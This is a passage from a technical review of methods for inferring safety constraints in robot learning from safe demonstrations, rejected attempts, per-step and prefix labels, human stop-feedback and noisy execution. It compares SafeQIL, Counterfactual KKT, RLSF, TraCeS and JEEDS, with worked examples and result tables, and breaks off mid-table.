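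Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that has to get round a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car cruises at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. For a sluggish version, both limits are 0.7. With the obstacle dead ahead, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a push can carry it into the obstacle before it has turned away.

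Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran the learning algorithm on them. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. The sluggish car has the larger tube, and in their plots the constraint learned from each car resembles that car's tube. The agile car's tube is almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that this is why earlier work, which mostly used agile systems, gave the impression that the method finds the failure set.

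The main evidence is the visual match. The paper also reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores over three training runs, but labels these as comparisons with the failure set rather than the tube. It attributes the remaining errors to limited coverage, since each additional task required training another full policy.

### A tube belongs to one car

A constraint is useful partly because it carries over to new tasks. A learned tube carries over to a new task with the same car, but it may not carry over to a different car.

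Suppose the demonstrators drove with worn brakes, so the learner has found that a car at 20 m/s must stay 40 m from the tree. In a car with good brakes, the learner will stay 15 m farther away than it needs to. This only makes the task take longer, unless the extra margin rules out every way of doing the task, a possibility Qadri and colleagues also raise.

In the opposite transfer, the borrowed tube does no harm if the learner plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes. Suppose a learner that watched cars with good brakes applies their limit of 25 m to a car with worn brakes. If it checks only whether the present state is permitted, it will brake at 25 m and hit the tree at about 12 m/s. If it plans ahead, it will find that braking from 30 m would still take it into the forbidden region, and that it has to start at 40 m.

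Qadri and colleagues disagree in part. They say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system makes a sluggish one too cautious, but their own lemma implies that this constraint allows the sluggish system the same policies as its own tube does. The sluggish system's tube contains the moderately agile system's, so a policy that avoids the larger tube also avoids the smaller. Conversely, a policy that avoids the smaller tube avoids the failure set, so by the lemma it also avoids the larger tube.

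One proposal for recovering the failure set itself is to learn a constraint from several systems and keep only the states that all of them forbid. With good and worn brakes, this leaves the tube for the good brakes, which still reaches 25 m from the tree at 20 m/s. The result is close to the failure set only if at least one of the systems is very agile.

### States that no expert visited

A learner trained only on safe attempts has to assume something about the states that never appear in them. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, compare the expert with a known reference controller that ignores safety, and attribute the differences to the constraint. They point out that an expert may depart from the reference for some other reason, in which case the learned constraint also forbids safe states that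 the expert skipped. For example, if a driver avoids a street because she finds it ugly, the learner will treat that street as forbidden.

SafeQIL, a method from Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assumes that unfamiliar states are probably unsafe. It never writes down a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner receives a mixture of the task reward $r_d$ and a safety penalty:

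$$R=\phi(s)\,r_d(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s)$$

When $\phi$ is 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1 and the task reward dominates, but when $\phi$ is 0.01, it is about −4.6 and the task reward hardly matters. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of any action in an unfamiliar state at the value of the closest demonstrated state, so that a large reward can't lead the learner into unfamiliar states.

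Papadopoulos and Vouros demonstrated four tasks by driving simulated robots with a keyboard, and gave each method 40 demonstrations per task. The table compares SafeQIL with an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignores the constraints. Cost measures how much the robot violates the constraints, and it was zero for the human drivers in every task.

| Task | Cost, ordinary learner | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ordinary learner | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
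|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press the right button | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92%, but it earned less reward than the human demonstrators in three of the four tasks and was less safe than they were in all four. It also learns by acting in the environment, so it breaks constraints during training even though its demonstrations are safe.

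In the goal task, Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose to 45.0. Without the limit on values, the cost was 29.0, lower than with the limit, but it varied much more between the three runs. The penalty therefore seems to matter more than the limit.

More demonstrations generally made the results worse. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost estimate in the goal task (the mean plus one standard deviation) was slightly higher than the ordinary learner's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the drivers' habits changed between sessions, so the demonstrations contained conflicting actions for the same situation. If so, the learner did worse because of differences between safe plans, which have nothing to do with the constraint.

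*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) makes a narrower assumption. It treats an unvisited state as suspect if going there would have given a higher reward than what the expert did. Other researchers had inferred constraints from higher-reward routes not taken, but this paper's method, Counterfactual KKT, needs neither a known model of the system nor any unsafe run. It first learns from the safe demonstrations how actions change the state. It then takes 24-step stretches of a demonstration, alters the expert's actions at random, and uses the learned model to predict where each altered version would lead. If a version would get a higher reward than the original, counting the estimated value of the state where it ends, the method trains the constraint to forbid it.

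The justification is a short proof. If an altered version of the demonstration earned more and broke no constraint, the expert could have taken it and carried on from there, so the original would not have been the best permitted behaviour. If the expert was perfect, the altered version must therefore break a constraint somewhere. The proof assumes an expert who found the best of all permitted trajectories, the true dynamics and exact values. Zhang and her co-authors don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly in practice. For example, if a driver takes the long way round because she has never heard of the short cut, the method will forbid the short cut.

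The second half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best permitted solution satisfies. If a small change to the expert's behaviour would increase the reward, an active constraint must prevent it. This gives the learner information about the constraint at the states the expert visited.

On five simulated robots, the method broke the hidden constraint 35% to 97% less often than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from runs that may be unsafe. With a four-legged robot under a speed limit, it broke the constraint in 2.8 steps per thousand, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. The method learned the constraint without unsafe data, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu trained the final policies for every method that learns an explicit constraint on the same mixed data, some of it unsafe.

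They also checked the assumption against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the altered runs that the method kept did break one, but this is weaker evidence where violations are common anyway. With a two-legged walker under a speed limit, 97% of the states in those runs were forbidden, but so were about 74% of the states in the mixed data. In both speed-limit tasks the reward increases with speed, so gaining reward means moving towards the limit. A ban on something that earns no reward would not show up in this way.

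The learned constraint may also cover more than the failure set, because the method raises the average score over all 24 steps of a forbidden run, including those before the violation. For one running robot, none of the kept runs violated the constraint at the first step and 83% did at the last, so the training also marks some of the states leading up to a violation as forbidden.

The two assumptions lead to different results when a driver never uses a car park that would save her no time. SafeQIL will treat the car park as dangerous, but Counterfactual KKT's assumption gives no grounds for doing so.

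### What a failed attempt adds

A recording of a collision includes states that no safe driver enters, so it can distinguish the two rules, which good driving could not do. Someone who knows the rule will object at the moment of impact if it is "don't hit the tree", but at 25 m if it is about speed and distance. The learner needs to know when the objection came, because a verdict on the whole drive would be the same in both cases.

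A collision does not show where the tube begins. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 30 m from the tree, but only at half strength, 4 m/s². She hits the tree at about 12.6 m/s, yet 30 m was a safe distance, because full braking would have stopped her in 25 m. To find the edge of the tube, the learner has to know whether the best driver could still have avoided the tree from each point. It can learn this from a model of the car or from other attempts that passed through similar states.

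In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) learn from other attempts, using hospital records of patients with sepsis, where nobody can experiment. They call a state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever the doctors do. They distinguish it from death and from the state just before the dead-end, which may be the last chance to act. For each treatment in each state, they estimate the patient's chance of dying if all later care is the best possible. This is the sum of the probabilities that the treatment leads to a dead-end, that the patient dies at once, and that the patient dies later in spite of that care. With invented figures of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the patient's chance of dying is at least 0.45, whatever care follows. They prove that choosing such a treatment no more than 55% of the time is enough to make its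 use fall as the risk of a dead-end rises. Because the calculation assumes the best care afterwards, it does not count doctors' later mistakes against the treatment. Similarly, a driver who brakes badly from 30 m could still have avoided failure at that point.

An estimated 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. This figure comes from records, not a trial. Where doctors rarely tried a treatment, the network has little data for predicting the outcome.

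Such a calculation needs successes as well as failures. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) includes a test with failures alone, in which a network learned to value each state of a simulated hopping robot at 0 if the robot had fallen, and otherwise at the value of the next state. The network classed every state as unsafe, because a value of 0 everywhere satisfies this rule perfectly. When Zhang, Chou and Chiu used only the altered runs in Counterfactual KKT, the learned constraint likewise rejected every state in their mixed data. The sepsis records avoid this problem because many patients survived.

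*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a method in which the robot imitates only successful runs and uses failed runs only to estimate how good each state is. In the paper's tests, this made navigation safer and kept performance strong.

### Crossing the line

Even a learner that knows the exact edge of the tube has only found when the attempt was lost. The driver who hit the tree at 6.9 m/s crossed the 25 m line at full speed, and at least three different stories end in that crossing:

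- She decided to brake 52 m from the tree and reacted in the usual 1.5 seconds. Her plan left too little room, so she made a strategy error.
- She decided at 55 m, which would have been just enough, but took 1.65 seconds to get her foot down. The plan was sound and the action came late, so she made an execution error.
- She pressed the pedal at exactly 25 m, and the brakes took 0.15 seconds to respond. That is a disturbance, and if it is rare she did nothing wrong.

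In all three stories, the car travels at 20 m/s until it is 22 m from the tree and then slows at 8 m/s². A learner that also records the pedal can recognise the third story. The first two differ only in when she made her decision.

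## Finding the violating step from a verdict on the whole attempt

Suppose a reviewer rejects a thousand-step recording for breaking a rule but doesn't mark which step broke it. The learner can rely on this rejection, but it is only a trajectory-level label, one verdict on the whole attempt. The learner has to turn it into per-step credit, the share of the verdict that belongs to each step.

### Elimination

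Divide the desk with the laptop into numbered cells, and suppose the robot doesn't know which of them are off limits. A cup crosses cells 2, 3 and 4, and the owner of the desk rejects the attempt. If the constraint is hard, at least one of the three cells is forbidden. She then accepts one attempt that passes through cell 2 and another that passes through cell 4. Every cell on an accepted path is permitted, so cell 3 must be the forbidden one. With $O(z)=1$ for a forbidden cell and $O(z)=0$ for a permitted one, the reasoning is

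$$O(2)+O(3)+O(4)\ge 1,\quad O(2)=0,\quad O(4)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad O(3)=1$$

If she had accepted only the path through cell 2, the constraint could forbid cell 3, cell 4 or both, and the recordings would give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) express this reasoning as an integer program, which searches for zeros and ones that satisfy one such condition per attempt. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, they set each cell in turn as permitted and search for a set of forbidden cells that still fits every attempt. If no such set exists, the cell must be forbidden.

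A rejection gives much less information than an acceptance. There are eight ways to mark three cells as permitted or forbidden. The rejected path excludes only the one in which all three are permitted, and the accepted path through cell 2 then cuts the remaining seven to three. If a path crosses ten unknown cells, a rejection excludes one of the 1,024 possible markings, while an acceptance excludes all but one. A long failed attempt therefore adds almost no information until other attempts have shown that most of its cells are permitted.

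The method also requires every verdict to be correct. If the owner overlooks a violation and accepts a path through cell 3, the method permanently marks that cell as permitted. The program then has no solution, because it must forbid one of three cells that are all marked as permitted.

### Routes that the demonstrator did not take

In the experiments of Chou and colleagues, the learner generated the rejected attempts itself from good ones. It was given how the system moves, where each task starts and ends, and what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. If that was path length, any physically possible route shorter than the demonstrator's must break some rule, as in Counterfactual KKT. The learner generated many such routes at random and treated each one as a rejected path.

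The method can also choose paths so that only one cell can be at fault. It moves one point of a demonstrated path and keeps the rest. If the altered path is shorter and still physically possible, the new point must be forbidden, since every other point lies on a path that was safe.

Chou and colleagues show how much this helps in a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, about 33.6 million sets of cells could be the forbidden region. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

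| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Safe paths and inferred unsafe ones | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ on whether one cell, another or both are forbidden. No task has a shorter route that passes through just one of the two, so additional perfect demonstrations would not help. Someone willing to judge a deliberate detour through one of the cells could settle at once whether that cell is forbidden.

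Chou and colleagues also prove that this kind of inference can identify a cell as forbidden with certainty only if the cell lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. A path that goes deeper also crosses other forbidden cells, and any of them could be the reason it was ruled out. This matters little if the learner's steps are no longer than the demonstrator's, because the learner can't reach the middle without crossing the cells near the edge. Some demonstrations provide no evidence about rejected routes, such as when the demonstrator wants the shortest path and walks in a straight line, because no shorter route exists.

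All of this depends on the demonstrator's skill. Suppose the best permitted route is 10 m long and others are 11 m, but she wanders and covers 12 m. A learner that assumes her route is the best will treat the 11 m routes as rejected. It will then mark a permitted cell as forbidden, mistaking her poor execution for a constraint, or find no solution if other attempts have already shown that every cell on one of those routes is permitted.

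The learner can allow for the demonstrator's clumsiness if it knows a bound on it. If her 12 m path is at most 20% longer than the best one, only routes shorter than $12/1.2=10$ m are certainly unsafe. This rule never marks a safe cell as unsafe, but it discards much of the evidence when the bound is loose. An alternative is to give each route a probability of being unsafe, as Chou and colleagues did for people who steered a simulated car round a box and between some trees. They treated a route that took less than 90% of the driver's effort as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell steadily to zero as the effort approached the driver's own. The learned obstacle was less accurate than in any of their other experiments, which they had expected because some routes must have been mislabelled.

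Elimination also works on accidental collisions, where the unknown may be the place of contact rather than the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) simulates a seven-joint arm that reached round a shelf and hit a box missing from its model. Excess torque at one joint showed only that something beyond that joint had touched an obstacle. The learner recorded 300 points on the end of the arm as a set containing at least one unsafe point, and marked the space the arm had already swept as safe. No single box-shaped obstacle fitted both the demonstrations and the collision, so the learner added a second one and planned a wider path. The arm reached its goal after 8.19 radians of joint movement, compared with 18.24 for a learner without the demonstrations and 143.31 for one that treated every untested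 path as clear.

### Spreading the verdict over every step

A robot with dozens of continuous measurements has too many cells to list, and people make mistakes when they judge its attempts. Later methods therefore train a neural network on many verdicts to estimate how likely each step is to break the rule. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes one such method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The learner practises a task, submits some of its own attempts to an evaluator and improves between rounds. The evaluator cuts an attempt into segments, which can be as long as the whole attempt, and rejects any segment that contains an unsafe step.

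Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate that a step is safe. The probability that the evaluator accepts a segment is then the product over its steps:

$$P(\text{accept})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)$$

Fitting this product directly to the verdicts breaks down when segments are long. If the network gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues found that the training signal quickly vanished or exploded. They therefore replace the probability that at least one step is unsafe, $1-\prod p$, with the probability that every step is unsafe, $\prod(1-p)$. This is the wrong description of almost any rejected attempt, but it makes each step a separate training example labeled with its segment's verdict. They prove that the new training loss is never smaller than the original, so a low value of the new loss guarantees a low value of the original.

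The best estimate under this loss is a simple ratio:

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_g$ is how often the step occurs in accepted segments and $d_b$ is how often it occurs in rejected ones. RLSF classifies a step as forbidden if the ratio is below one half. A truly forbidden step never occurs in an accepted segment, so its ratio is zero and RLSF always classifies it correctly.

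The method can label harmless steps as forbidden. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to carry coffee, all starting at the kitchen counter, and the evaluator rejects 70 of them. The ratio for the counter is 0.3, so the method labels standing there as forbidden. Chirra and colleagues prove that the method makes no other kind of mistake if the verdicts are correct and cover every state. Under those conditions, a policy that is safe by the learned cost is also safe by the true cost, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

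They assume that the learner knows the limit on total cost. An inflated cost reaches that limit too early, so they tried raising the limit by a constant in a task where a simulated car circles close to a boundary. The reward improved, but nobody knows in advance how inflated the cost is, and the guarantee no longer holds if the constant is too large.

One verdict per attempt was enough in seven simulated tasks where the robot had to stay within a region or below a speed. In one, a small robot had to circle within a boundary. After verdicts on about 890 attempts, it broke the constraint in 1.9% of its steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run of a learner given the true cost. Two methods that imitate accepted attempts and avoid rejected ones broke it in 11% and 35% of steps, even though they received a verdict on every attempt they made.

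Whole-attempt verdicts did not work where violations were brief. In tasks with small obstacles, the robot touches one for only a moment in a run of 1,000 steps, so Chirra and colleagues had to label every step. In the driving tasks, an untrained car was so dangerous that the evaluator would have rejected every long segment, and a learner given only rejections has nothing to compare them with. For one obstacle task, the evaluator judged 7,892 attempts step by step, giving about 7.9 million verdicts. That was feasible only because the evaluator in these experiments was a script with access to the true cost, not a person.

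They also used a cost learned with one robot to train another that is harder to control. The results were close to those with the true cost, with fewer violations but somewhat less reward. The cost may have transferred because they had withheld the first robot's speed and acceleration from the network. Without that information, a network can learn where the obstacles are, but not the backward reachable tube, which depends on speed.

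### One factor for each step

In many situations nobody could write down the limit either. A car may leave its lane to avoid a pothole at low speed, but the same swerve on a clear road at high speed is unacceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the cost nor the limit. It assumes that violations are irreversible, so an attempt that has broken the rule by step 40 still counts as a violation at step 400. This holds for entering a forbidden space and for exceeding a total number of offences, but not for a limit on average speed, because a driver who is over the limit halfway can still bring the average down.

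Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that the attempt has not broken the rule by step $t$. Irreversibility means that $P_t$ can only fall or stay level as the attempt goes on. Each step therefore has a factor between 0 and 1, and the factors multiply to give the estimate for the whole attempt:

$$q_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}},\qquad \hat p=q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T$$

A factor near 1 means that the step made a violation hardly more likely, and a low factor means that it made one much more likely. Suppose four steps have the factors 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95. Their product is 0.277, so the attempt probably broke the rule. The values of $-\log q_t$ for the four steps are 0.01, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.05, which add up to 1.29. Step three accounts for 94% of that total.

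The network learns the factors from verdicts alone. With $\psi=1$ for an accepted attempt and $\psi=0$ for a rejected one, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\big[\psi\log\hat p+(1-\psi)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

If the evaluator rejects the four-step attempt, the loss is 0.32, and if she accepts it, the loss is 1.29. Training on an accepted attempt pushes all its factors towards 1. Training on a rejected attempt pushes the product down, but the loss doesn't depend on which factor falls. A step that also occurs in many accepted attempts has to keep a high factor, so training lowers the factors of the steps that don't. This is elimination again, but it can tolerate an occasional wrong verdict.

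The network also has the same limitation. In the example of the cup that crossed cells 2, 3 and 4, only cell 2 has been cleared. Factors of 0.1 and 1 for cells 3 and 4 give a product of 0.1, as do 1 and 0.1, or 0.316 and 0.316. All three pairs have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on incidental details of the network and its training. The integer program would report the ambiguity, whereas the network outputs a number for each cell anyway.

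To train a policy, Low and colleagues require that the evaluator accept at least a share $d$ of its attempts, usually 0.9. Standard methods for constrained problems need a sum of costs, and this requirement concerns an average of products. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the requirement holds whenever

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log q_t\Big]\le -\log d$$

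For $d=0.9$, the limit on the right is 0.105, and the four-step attempt exceeds it twelvefold. The replacement is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 95% of a policy's attempts are certain to pass and the rest have a 5% chance. The evaluator would accept about 95% of them, more than the required 90%, but the average cost is 0.15, which is above the limit, so the learner still has to become more careful.

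The network also keeps a running summary of the attempt so far, which the policy receives as an input. This matters because the same step can be harmless early on and decisive later. In the tests, every offending step added 1 to the attempt's total, and the hidden limit was 25. Under such a rule, "the violating step" is only the one at which the total passed the limit, and it is no worse than the offending steps before it.

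### What the tests found

Low and colleagues trained simulated robots on twelve tasks. The table gives the average total cost per attempt on eight of them, with the number of labelled attempts in brackets. TraCeS and the simple baseline were given neither the cost nor the limit of 25. RLSF was given the limit, and the reference learner was given both.

| Task | Reference learner | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS |
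|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 21.5 | 1.6 (3,244) | 25.3 (12,000) | 16.2 (5,830) |
| PointCircle2 | 29.1 | 2.6 (3,422) | 22.7 (12,000) | 19.8 (5,465) |
| CarCircle1 | 23.5 | 33.8 (7,479) | 28.2 (12,000) | 11.3 (4,005) |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 20.2 (7,601) | 44.0 (12,000) | 11.9 (4,341) |
| Ant | 14.4 | 5.8 (9,036) | 20.3 (6,000) | 19.5 (4,657) |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 0.5 (4,349) | 99.7 (6,000) | 22.4 (2,749) |
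| Hopper | 29.1 | 20.4 (6,690) | 284.2 (6,000) | 17.1 (2,993) |
| Walker2d | 10.3 | 0.3 (15,227) | 16.7 (6,000) | 24.1 (5,735) |

TraCeS kept its average cost within 25 on all twelve tasks, while the baseline exceeded 25 on seven of them. The gap was widest for Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, where TraCeS had a cost of 17.1 after 2,993 labelled attempts and the baseline had 284.2 after 6,000. The baseline separately estimates a cost for each step and a limit. Adding the same amount to both leaves its predictions unchanged, and Low and colleagues suspect this made the baseline erratic.

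The comparison with RLSF is less one-sided. RLSF's cost was far below the limit in five of the eight tasks, and it also earned more reward than TraCeS in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. But RLSF had the advantage of being given the limit, and in Walker2d it used more than twice as many labelled attempts as TraCeS. TraCeS earned 1% to 21% less reward than the reference learner in every task except Hopper.

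These figures are averages, whereas the method is meant to give a 90% chance that an attempt stays within the limit. With an average of 24.1 for Walker2d, many single attempts could have gone over 25.

The labels also gave more than one verdict per attempt. For the tasks in the table, the evaluator judged the attempt so far every 20 steps, or 50 times in a full run of 1,000 steps. Low and colleagues gave RLSF the same labels and trained both networks beforehand on existing data. The proper test of a verdict on the whole attempt is an extra experiment with a single label at the end of each of 5,000 attempts. There, a single verdict was enough in two of the four tasks. The cost was 16.6 for Ant and 6.2 for a car on a track, but 26.6 for an ant-like robot on a track and 50.8 for HalfCheetah, where the runs also varied widely.

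To check whether the method assigns cost to the right steps, they compared the learned costs with the true ones, which the learner was never given. In their plots, the learned cost usually peaks near the step at which the total passes 25. Its average over five steps around that point is higher than its average over the whole attempt, and its average over steps with no true cost is lower. The verdicts alone had already narrowed down where the total passes 25. On the track tasks, the evaluator gave a verdict every five steps, which narrowed the crossing to a five-step window. For Walker2d and Ant, the verdicts narrowed it to 20 steps, and the network had to learn where in that window it fell.

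Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as robust to moderate label noise, but the results depend on the robot. Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 when they flipped 5% of the labels at random, and to 49.0 when they flipped 20%. Ant's cost stayed below 25 throughout. They also acknowledge that the learner violates constraints during training, and that the method may need recalibration if the evaluator's standards change over time.

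The only test with a human judge was small. A person watched 150-step attempts by a simulated cheetah robot and rejected any in which it fell over. Each method learned from 100 of these verdicts in each of three runs, with no other reward. The judge then watched ten new attempts per run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 attempts with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the baseline. TraCeS's lead of five attempts over RLSF could easily be luck, and the test covered only falls, which are about the easiest violation to see.

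### Steps that merely come before a violation

Suppose the woman who carries the coffee answers her phone and takes the cup over the laptop whenever she is in a hurry, and never otherwise. The owner of the desk rejects all of those attempts and accepts the others. The phone call and the short cut then occur in exactly the same recordings, so a network trained on the verdicts can attribute the rejections to either. More attempts of the same sort won't help, because telling the two apart requires an attempt with only one of them, such as one in which she answers her phone but carries the coffee around the laptop.

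Low and colleagues say that their method does not recover the true cost. They call the per-step credits "control-relevant safety surrogates rather than identifiable recovery of hidden ground-truth costs". They also warn that sparser labels make it harder to distinguish steps that merely accompany a violation from steps that are diagnostic of one. But they use "diagnostic" to mean disproportionately associated with rejected attempts, and the phone call would meet that definition. Even a perfect result would therefore show only that a step is associated with rejection.

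This may be less serious for a learner that practises. If it wrongly blames the phone, it will stop answering calls but keep crossing the laptop, and its attempts will still be rejected. Since it answered no calls in those attempts, it can shift the blame to the short cut across the laptop. This is part of the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to run on purpose. But Chirra and colleagues point out that the correction works in only one direction. If the learned cost is too low somewhere, the policy goes there and gets a rejection, while if it is too high, the policy stays away and never finds out. A learner that blames both the phone and the short cut will therefore avoid both for good. A learner that has only recordings of other people's attempts can't correct itself in either direction.

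TraCeS has the same problem with the car and the tree. With only one verdict per drive, the network can place the whole drop at the 25 m line, at the moment of impact or anywhere in between, with the same loss. A verdict partway through the drive resolves this. If the evaluator confirms that the car had not yet hit anything at 10 m, the drop must come later.

### Finer labels and what they cost

Such a partial verdict is a label on a prefix, the attempt up to some step. If violations are irreversible, the evaluator can use prefix labels to find the first one efficiently by binary search. In an attempt of 1,000 steps, the evaluator first checks whether the rule was already broken by step 500 and, if so, whether it was broken by step 250. The table gives the number of answers needed for an attempt of this length.

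| Place of the first violation known to within | Answers if every checkpoint gets a verdict | Answers when searching by halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (one verdict at the end) | 1 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 4 |
| 20 steps | 50 | 6 |
| 1 step | 1,000 | 10 |

The search needs ten questions instead of a thousand, but it finds only the first violation. A robot that bumps into six obstacles in one run needs a verdict on each collision, which is why RLSF's obstacle tasks needed so much feedback. The questions also get harder as the search narrows. Most people can judge whether a car left its lane during a drive, but few could name the exact frame, and two evaluators would probably name different ones.

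Low and colleagues tested the effect of giving verdicts every 100 steps instead of every 20, with 1,000 labelled attempts per run. Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 26.3 and Walker2d's from 22.6 to 28.0, while Ant's fell slightly, from 16.3 to 14.0. Low and colleagues suggest that a good Walker2d policy works close to the limit, so small errors in assigning blame have large effects.

A person can also mark the moment by stopping the agent. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) presents a probabilistic model of how a supervisor decides to stop the agent, and uses Bayesian inference to identify the dangerous states from the stops. The agent inferred the constraints in a simulated safety task. The thesis behind this work, *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, 2022), reports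 that 100 volunteers supplied stops to check the model. A poster, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), describes the match between the model and human stops as reasonably good.

Stopping the agent takes the supervisor one action and gives both a verdict and a time, but someone has to watch while the agent runs. The stop also doesn't come at the violation itself. If the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react and the agent takes ten steps per second, the stop comes 15 steps after whatever alarmed her, so a learner that blames the last step before the stop will usually blame the wrong one. She may also see trouble coming and stop the agent before it breaks any rule. The stop then marks where she thinks failure becomes hard to avoid. To interpret the time of a stop, the learner needs assumptions about how quickly the supervisor reacts and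 how far ahead she looks.

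## Poor execution: separating the intended action from the action performed

Even when a supervisor marks the exact step where an attempt went wrong, we still don't know whether the demonstrator meant to do what she did there. In darts, for example, a throw usually misses the point the player aimed at, and observers can see where the dart landed but not where she was aiming.

### One miss, two players

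Suppose target A pays 10 points if the dart hits it and costs 20 if the dart misses. Target B pays 4 either way. For a player who hits A with probability $p$, aiming at A is worth on average

$$10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$$

This is more than 4 only if $p$ is above 0.8. A player who hits 90% of the time earns 7 points per throw at A, so she is right to aim there. A player who hits 70% of the time earns 1 point and would do better with B.

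Now both players aim at A and miss by a centimetre, producing identical recordings. The 90% player made an execution error and should aim at A again, while the 70% player made a strategy error and should switch to B.

A plan has to be judged together with the accuracy of the player who carries it out. The 70% player's plan was unsound, even though a dart that went where he intended would have hit A, because he can only choose where to aim and his throws scatter around that point. If he practises until he hits 85% of the time, the same plan becomes sound.

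Whether a robot should copy a player's target depends on the robot's own hit rate. A robot that hits A 95% of the time should copy the 70% player's target, even though aiming there was a mistake for him. A robot that hits A 60% of the time would lose 2 points per throw on average, so it should not copy the 90% player, even when her dart hits.

To explain the miss, the learner therefore needs an estimate of the player's accuracy. That would be easy to measure if the intended target were given, but a good guess about the target depends on how accurate the player is.

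### Estimating both skills at once

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, treat this as one problem with two unknowns. They describe a player as a decision component, which picks a target $t$, and an execution component, which adds random noise to it. The action that everyone sees is

$$x=t+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

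Execution skill is the standard deviation $\sigma$, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a steadier hand. The value of a target depends on $\sigma$, because the dart may land anywhere near it:

$$V(t,\sigma)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[R(t+\varepsilon)\big]$$

$R$ is the reward for each landing point. Decision-making skill is a number $\lambda$ that says how reliably the player picks valuable targets:

$$P(t\mid\sigma,\lambda)=\frac{e^{\lambda V(t,\sigma)}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\lambda V(t',\sigma)}}$$

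If $\lambda$ is zero, the player aims at random. As it grows, the player picks the best target more and more reliably.

If the learner could see the targets, it would only have to take the standard deviation of the differences $x-t$. Sena and Howard's participants made something like this possible when they pointed at a plant before reaching for it. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera use the calculation only as a yardstick, because a recording normally contains no targets. Their own method, Joint Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill (JEEDS), works as follows:

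1. List many possible pairs of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, and give each pair a starting probability.
2. For each $\sigma$, calculate the value of every target.
3. For each pair, use those values to calculate how likely the player is to aim at each target.
4. When a dart lands at $x$, calculate how likely that was for each pair. This means adding up, over all targets, the probability of aiming there times the probability of landing at $x$ from there:

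$$P(x\mid\sigma,\lambda)=\sum_t P(t\mid\sigma,\lambda)\,P(x\mid t,\sigma)$$

5. Multiply each pair's probability by this number, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and repeat for the next dart.
6. To estimate a skill, average its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

The game with targets A and B shows why the two skills have to be considered together. Suppose a dart lands just outside A, far from B, and the thrower is equally likely to be the 90% player or the 70% player. The table shows how the explanation changes with the $\lambda$ that the learner assumes for both players.

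| Assumed $\lambda$ | 90% player aims at A | 70% player aims at A | Probability that the 90% player threw the dart |
|---|---|---|---|
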